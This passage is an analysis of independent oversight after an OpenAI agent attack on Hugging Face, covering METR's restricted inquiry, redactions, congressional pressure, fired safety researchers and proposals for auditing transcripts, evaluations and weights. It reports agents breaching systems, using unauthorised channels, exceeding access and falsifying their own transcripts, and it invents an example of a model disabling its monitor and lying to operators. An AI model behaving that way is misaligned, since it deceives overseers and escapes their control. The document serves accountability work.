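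- They could question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine of them in some depth.
- They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, which pay for running OpenAI's models.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could study what the model had done but not test whether it would have done the same with different instructions.

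The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. None of the seven concerned OpenAI's decisions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

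An overseer would probably have started with the subjects that METR's terms excluded. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and the company still resumed its cybersecurity tests in July. METR's terms gave it no reason to ask who approved resuming the tests.

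OpenAI said the period began on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal system that the agents misused, and ended on July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those are sensible limits for an account of one attack, though METR had no mandate to check the first date. They left out the earlier incidents in May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so for most of the preceding days the investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

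### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts its staff had selected, then about 200 more when they asked. The full set of message board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material, and on August 3 they proposed a broader set of records. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time.

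| Visit | New material | Coverage of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 280 selected transcripts; 1.2 million message board entries | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | Explanations of how OpenAI had selected the records | Roughly 30 percent |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already supplied | A bit over 90 percent |

The coverage figures come from a test the investigators ran on their second visit. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages, arrived at the figure of roughly 30 percent, and invited the investigators back to see a larger collection.

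This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a single text search that the investigators could understand and assess. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They found the probable author of six more and could not explain the remaining one.

The messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so a message with no matching transcript revealed a gap. Few readers in controlled rooms have had such a good way to detect missing records. In the CIA-run room, Senate staff noticed missing documents only because they remembered them. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could have hidden a gap by removing matching items from each. METR relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed no evidence to the contrary.

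The extra visits changed the investigators' findings as well as their coverage. They didn't discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, their report would have treated those records as genuine.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

For three people working six days, 1,300 transcripts averages about 72 per person per day. The actual pace was less even, because around 1,000 of the transcripts were new on the two-day third visit, or about 170 per person per day.

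Nobody could read the transcripts at that rate. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Working eight hours a day, the three investigators could have read fewer than three transcripts of that length in six days, and ten people could have read 96 in 60 days.

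OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model did most of the reading. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators had the model search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records, and then checked some of the passages it flagged. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For several of the searches, including the one for evasion of security checks, the investigators did not have time to read much of the final output.

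METR reported several weaknesses in this method. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it summarised a malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system process some of its most confidential records, unless the model could run on OpenAI's own machines.

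The records themselves had faults:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified entries. All those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones could have escaped notice.
- Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity.
- The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Where they could check, the typical error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours out.
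- By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered them, but could not exclude it.

METR was less confident in its account than it would have been for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. It also said that without AI, the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time it had. The length of the transcripts supports this claim. With more time, people could still have read a larger random sample of the transcripts themselves, which is the best available check on an AI reader's summaries.

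### What OpenAI could remove from the report

The investigators drafted part of their first report at OpenAI, and the company sent the text to their outside accounts the next morning. They wrote later versions off-site and submitted each one to OpenAI for comment. OpenAI responded on August 2, 12, 20 and 24, and its responses included redactions from the second round onwards. Both sides published their reports at the same time, two days after the last round. OpenAI had seen METR's draft and drawn on the investigation for its own report, which METR did not see in advance.

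OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its access. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on a description of what kind of information was missing.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. It omitted one passage that was not among the thirty because the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

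The report's first page has a redaction summary statement. According to this statement, apart from the cuts noted in the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe it, the statement would have had to disclose that. Readers would then have known to distrust the conclusions, even without knowing what was missing. This is more informative than the asterisks in reports by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which show where a cut is but not whether it matters.

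Despite the statement, at least one cut keeps readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR estimated that the agents lost 7.5 percent of their running time to technical resets after they found the message board. It added that this figure overstates how much activity is missing, but OpenAI redacted the reasons.

METR relies on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with them. It said the investigators were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive claims, but said it had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

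The unusually frank admission makes the report more credible on facts than on tone. An outsider cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed future access. Refusing payment did not remove this pressure, because evaluators also value access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, got a better term in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

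### A strong precedent or a restricted audit

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for similar independent investigations. OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own inquiry, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and made busy staff available to answer questions.

Senator Richard Blumenthal was much more critical. In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, supplied data on only one week and limited other access. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and why it had restricted the period the data covered.

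METR's account supports much of this criticism. The official period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts came from one week. The complaint about the subjects OpenAI put off limits is stronger than the complaint about access to data, since OpenAI eventually handed over most of what the investigators asked for.

Blumenthal also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers found on an abandoned German website after the investigators' report came out. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had written them over several weeks. The investigators had not been looking for such posts, and METR had stated plainly that it had not examined whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. But a reader who saw only headlines about an independent investigation could easily have assumed that someone had checked for one.

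Both sides can be right, because they compared the three visits with different alternatives. The public learned far more from the visits than it would have from a report by OpenAI alone, but far less than it would have from an inquiry whose members could choose their own questions.

Future investigations of this kind might also be harder. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers had warned that technical changes could obstruct similar investigations. Access to transcripts is much less useful if a model does more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

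### Congress asks for the logs

On August 10, before METR had finished, 29 members of the House, led by Texas Democrat Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the attack and answer 23 questions by August 24 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The signatories included Pramila Jayapal, Ro Khanna and Stephen Lynch, who had all been involved in disputes over government reading rooms. They asked for either the text of the agents' reasoning or a detailed description of it.

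OpenAI replied on August 31, referring the members to a conference talk, a blog post, METR's report, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Two days later Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release." He also complained that OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told any government agency about the attack. He set a new deadline of September 15. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he similarly rebuked Anthropic, which had disclosed security incidents of its own.

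As Casar pointed out, supervised access differs from publication. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for not publishing everything, because the logs record how agents broke into a real company and competitors could use the raw reasoning to train models. A confidential viewing for members and their staff would have met most of those objections. In his two letters to OpenAI, Casar neither asked for one nor mentioned being offered one. Members would also have needed technical help and AI tools like METR's, because a legislator could have read only a small part of one transcript in an afternoon.

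Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation in September. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records. "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on," he wrote, as quoted in *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026). The Next Web noted that his letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI was not legally required to comply.

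Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16, where a researcher who had investigated the attack was due to speak. Senators could ask such a person questions that a published report does not answer, but it is unclear how much OpenAI's terms would have let the researcher say beyond that report.

Other authorities could compel OpenAI to produce documents. Fifteen states had told the company to preserve evidence, and California's attorney general subpoenaed it (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*). The FTC declined to discuss its investigation further (CBS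 News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Federal law generally keeps confidential what companies produce in response to such subpoenas.

California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear whether that count came from subpoenaed records. If it did, the subpoena produced evidence on the same question that METR had agreed not to examine.

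Voluntary access was much quicker than subpoenas. The investigators started work eight days after OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents were responsible, while the FTC's subpoenas came 12 weeks after the admission. But a subpoena lets the overseer choose what to ask for and keep copies of what it receives, and the company cannot edit the conclusions.

### The dismissal of METR's contact

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. According to KJZZ, Balesni said he had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack.

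OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found the three fired safety researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group.

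The researchers denied wrongdoing, and each described a different reason for being fired:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. Talking to METR was his job, he told readers on X, according to Scripps News.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He said he never had.
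- Wang said that the company fired her for opening an executive's e-mail. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and said she could not get the IT department to remove it.

In a joint letter, the fired safety researchers also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts and were not the source for a press article about OpenAI's new model designs. Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

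Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, took up the case in a letter dated October 29. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, writes that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the three employees' personal phones. It found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in their chats with Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators.

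The House members asked what the employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered them.

Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Because the messages disappeared, the researchers cannot produce the texts that might clear them, and OpenAI may be unable to show what it believes they gave away. A company that grants supervised access has a legitimate complaint if its staff pass confidential material to the visitors by another route. But the investigators depended on OpenAI's staff to explain how the datasets were assembled, and METR thanked the staff for being forthcoming.

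Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI kept the relationship, and in November METR was one of four groups that signed agreements for further assessments. The effect on employees may last longer because, if Korbak's account is accurate, whoever succeeds him as METR's contact has a good reason to say as little as possible.

OpenAI and METR could have reduced that risk by listing in writing what the contact was free to discuss and by using a message channel whose records both sides kept.

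## A reading room for AI evidence reported by employees

When OpenAI admitted METR's researchers, it also decided which questions they could answer. An employee who names a test run and a date gives an overseer a question the company did not choose, but the overseer still needs access to the file on that run.

### Who can demand the file

The European Commission has the broadest powers on paper. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let it request documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, using independent experts if it wishes. A provider that refuses risks a fine. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). An employee could therefore identify a test run to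 the Commission's AI Office, which could request it to check compliance with the Act. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI says it did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers.

A congressional committee can subpoena a named file, and a company cannot refuse merely because the file contains trade secrets. A company that defies a subpoena can face contempt proceedings or a lawsuit, though either may take many months. The letters that Greg Casar and Josh Hawley sent OpenAI were not legally binding. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

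California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, but it creates no right to inspect the evidence. The law covers only warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments narrowed which employees qualify, according to Winshell (2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Someone who reports that a model deceived its testers might not be protected. The state's attorney general can still subpoena records under his other powers, as he did with OpenAI.

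Government AI institutes depend on companies' consent to test their models. They sometimes find misconduct themselves, as when Britain's AI Security Institute recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking unsanctioned actions that involved real outside accounts. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

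Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months, also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, but they could probably open a named test run without asking anyone to fetch it.

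OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too, but the terms announced in November are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more records, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule makes Apollo a poor choice for an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

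### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal's best chance of a vote. These employment protections would make it safer for an employee to identify a relevant file, but someone else would still have to obtain access to it.

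Other proposals deal with access. Blumenthal says his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, still a bill, would require independent audits. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. President Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new rules for AI. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will lapse.

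For now, if a company won't share evidence that an employee has pointed to, an overseer can get it only with a subpoena or, where the EU AI Act applies, the European Commission's powers.

### Logs

Transcripts are the easiest AI evidence to examine in a reading room, because people can read them and software can search them. METR proposed in July 2026 that outside investigators of serious incidents get complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wanted investigators to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar behaviour had occurred during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal.

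The first trials of such access are small. Transluce's staff were due to start six weeks at OpenAI in early December 2026, with permission to read a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. METR is to sample transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

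On-site access does not prove that the transcripts are the originals, so a company could also record a hash of each transcript when the run ends, much as Delaware's federal court requires a hash for every file of source code. To avoid giving the overseer millions of hashes, the company could hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value remained. It would deposit that value with the overseer the same day.

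The deposited value reveals nothing useful about the transcripts, but the company cannot later change, add or remove one without producing a different value. To show that a particular transcript was among a million, the company needs only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

Hashing can only reveal changes made after the hash is deposited, so a company that starts hashing after an employee complains may be too late. A hash also cannot show that a transcript is truthful. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, and those transcripts would still have matched their hashes.

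### Evaluations

An evaluation report is a claim about how a model behaved under certain conditions. To check that claim, the overseer's experts have to run the test again, not just read the report. They need the same version of the model, the instructions and tools it had, the program that scored its answers, and enough computing power. A company can keep all of this on its own premises.

The second result will rarely match the first exactly, because models do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a company reports that its model broke a rule in 5 of 100 attempts. If the experts count 9 in another 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. If they count 25, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, and the company has to explain what differed.

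A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showing this effect. The experts should therefore first reproduce the original test as closely as they can, and only then vary it to see what caused the behaviour. METR's proposal includes a more expensive check, in which researchers train a model without parts of the training data and see whether it still misbehaves.

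Access to the model matters a great deal here, and METR did not have it for the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and to use some of its own tools, but it cannot publish any results about internal-only models. An employee's warning could well concern such a model before the public has heard of it. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is not a public authority.

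### Weights

To examine a model's weights, an expert has to load them onto a computer, then question the model or use interpretability tools, which measure what happens inside the model as it answers. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, does this kind of work. An overseer might need the weights to check whether a model will still do what an employee saw it do.

The simplest arrangement is a machine at the company, with no network connection. The company keeps the weights, and the experts type questions and read the answers. But whoever runs the machine may see the questions, and a company that knows them could train its next model to pass the test.

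A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that could keep both sides' secrets. It encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. An inspection might work like this:

1. The company and the overseer agree on a program that will run the test, and each checks its code.
2. The enclave produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded.
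3. The company sends in the encrypted weights, and the overseer sends in encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as a score and a few sample answers.

The program can also compute the hash of the weights. The experts can compare it with the hash the company deposited when it ran the original test, to check that the company has not loaded a better-behaved model. Chipmakers already sell processors with enclaves, including ones for AI, but researchers have extracted secrets from several kinds by tampering with the hardware. The overseer's questions are therefore more exposed if the machine is in the company's building, and the weights are more exposed if it is in a government building.

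There is a good case for leaving weights with the company, because outside evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A limit on how much data can leave the room gives further protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which is ten million times the size of a 200-kilobyte set of notes (about 33,000 words). Someone who smuggled out 200 kilobytes of weights each day in place of notes would need more than 27,000 years to remove the whole model, or almost 7,000 years if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size.

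The limit has to cover every way information can leave the room, including the company's own network connections. It does little to protect short secrets, such as a sentence describing a new training method, so somebody still has to read the notes before anyone takes them out.

### An illustration

This example is invented. An employee of an AI company tells a Senate subcommittee that in test run 418, on March 12, the model switched off the software monitoring it and then told its operators that monitoring was on. The company stated in its published safety report that it had observed no such behaviour. The run produced 4,000 transcripts, but the employee has taken no records from the company.

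1. The subcommittee's investigators write down the run, the date and the conduct. They keep the employee's name out of anything the company will see.
2. The subcommittee tells the company to preserve six months of test records. It then subpoenas access to 20 runs, including run 418, with an index listing every transcript and its hash.
3. The chair and the ranking member each choose an expert. Both experts declare their investments and past employers. At the read-in they learn the room's rules and sign a confidentiality agreement. They need no security clearances, because the material is a company secret.
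4. The experts draw 150 transcripts at random from each of the 20 runs, using the index. They copy all 3,000 to a computer in the room that the subcommittee's technician controls, and read the 150 from run 418.
5. They search all 4,000 transcripts from run 418 for commands that stop the monitoring software, on a full copy of the 20 runs, so the company cannot see which run interests them.
6. A reviewer appointed by the subcommittee checks their notes and draft finding for trade secrets. The company can request cuts within five working days, and the reviewer decides.

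If 2 percent of the transcripts show the reported conduct, each random draw has a 98 percent chance of missing it. The chance that all 150 draws miss it is 0.98 to the 150th power, or about 5 percent, so the experts have about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one example. If the company chose the 150 transcripts, it could pick them all from the 3,920 that don't show the conduct, and the experts would find no examples however carefully they read.

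Rare conduct requires a much larger sample:

| Share of transcripts showing the conduct | 50 drawn | 150 drawn | 500 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 95% | More than 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

*Chance of drawing at least one example*

These figures assume that the experts recognise the conduct whenever they see it. If they miss three cases in ten, the 95 percent chance falls to about 88 percent. A sample with no examples would suggest that the conduct was uncommon, but it would not show that the employee was wrong, and the search might still find the conduct.

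Suppose the experts find four examples in the 150, or 2.7 percent. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 percent. They then search the whole run and find 83, or 2.1 percent, and read each one to make sure the software has not matched an innocent command.

Reading a sample of transcripts takes longer than drawing it. Reading 150 transcripts of 20,000 words each would take 200 hours at a normal speed, or about two and a half working weeks for two people. For transcripts as long as those in the Hugging Face case, an AI system would have to do most of the reading, and people would read a random sample themselves to check its work.

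The subcommittee could publish a two-sentence finding without revealing any code, training method or name: "In a test in March, the model disabled its monitoring in 83 of 4,000 transcripts and told its operators it had not. The company had reported no such behaviour."

### Whether the request identifies the employee

If the subcommittee asked only for run 418, the company could suspect the few people who had worked on it. Asking for 20 runs would make the list of suspects longer, and routine inspections would protect the employee better. If an overseer drew 20 of a company's 400 runs at random every month, each run would have a 5 percent chance of being chosen without a tip, and the overseer could occasionally include one that an employee had named. Staff should wait a few weeks after a tip before requesting the records, if the records are safe, and should keep their search history on their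 own machine.

None of this is enough when very few people know about the conduct, or when the employee has already complained to a manager. The published finding will then identify him even if the request did not. An overseer should tell him so before she acts and let him decide, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

Legal protection applies only after the employer has retaliated, and a company can usually find another reason for a dismissal. According to Financial Express, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work with outsiders in ways that used to be normal. Employees who see the dispute may decide to stay silent, whoever is right about the dismissals.

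METR has proposed that companies allow evaluators to interview staff in private, which would at least let employees speak without telling their employer. But a company that logs visits and messages could still work out who had talked to whom. It is safer for employees to report to an overseer outside the building, who can then ask the questions herself.

### Whether the company can curate the evidence

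A complete index, hashes deposited early and a random draw make it hard for a company to remove awkward transcripts later. Experts can compare records kept for different purposes, such as transcripts and computing bills. If the bills show that a test ran for nine hours but the transcripts cover only six, the company has to account for the other three. Interviews help the overseer find records it did not know to request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She objected that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

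These checks cannot recover information that a company never recorded, or deleted before anyone told it to preserve its records. The employee's account is then the main evidence, and a missing file supports that account but doesn't prove it. The overseer can discourage such gaps by requiring companies to keep test records for a fixed period and treating an unexplained loss as a violation in itself. Embedded evaluators cannot impose these rules, but they can disclose the gaps. For example, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

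### Whether the state has enough experts

An overseer could check one test run without a large permanent staff. Two specialists and a technician could do the hypothetical inspection in about a month. Money is not the main obstacle for the nonprofits that might supply them, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Larger investigations would soon exhaust this pool. METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it says a full investigation could take weeks or months. If each investigation took three people eight weeks, all 44 would take about 20 person-years. An overseer could investigate the worst cases and check a random sample of the rest.

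Independence is harder to secure. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A public overseer should hear objections to an expert but make the final choice. In the United States, the overseer would still have to recruit from a small field in which almost everyone has worked with someone at the company.

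In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models in separate classified sessions, Anews reported. Such briefings are useful preparation, but staff cannot use them to check whether a test happened as an employee described.

### Whether secrecy buries the finding

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that details could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive information about computing and training. These reasons justify removing a working attack method from a finding, but not the fact that the company's safety report was wrong.

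The rules on publication should therefore be settled before anyone reads the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, however, need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks.

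Under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction guards against rumours, but it also means that an employee's account is of little public use without documents to support it.

A public overseer can bargain from a stronger position. She can set a deadline for objections, let a neutral reviewer decide them, and commit in advance to publishing at least a description of the conduct, how often it occurred and whether the company had reported it. A member of Congress may also be able to state the finding on the floor, where the Constitution protects what members say.

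The remaining danger is that the overseer may want to keep the finding secret. A committee majority friendly to the company could withhold it, and the AI Office could settle the matter privately. In Congress, giving the committee's minority the right to publish the agreed summary would help. The experts could also have the right to announce that they had delivered a finding, without revealing its contents. Neither rule would force an official to act on the finding.
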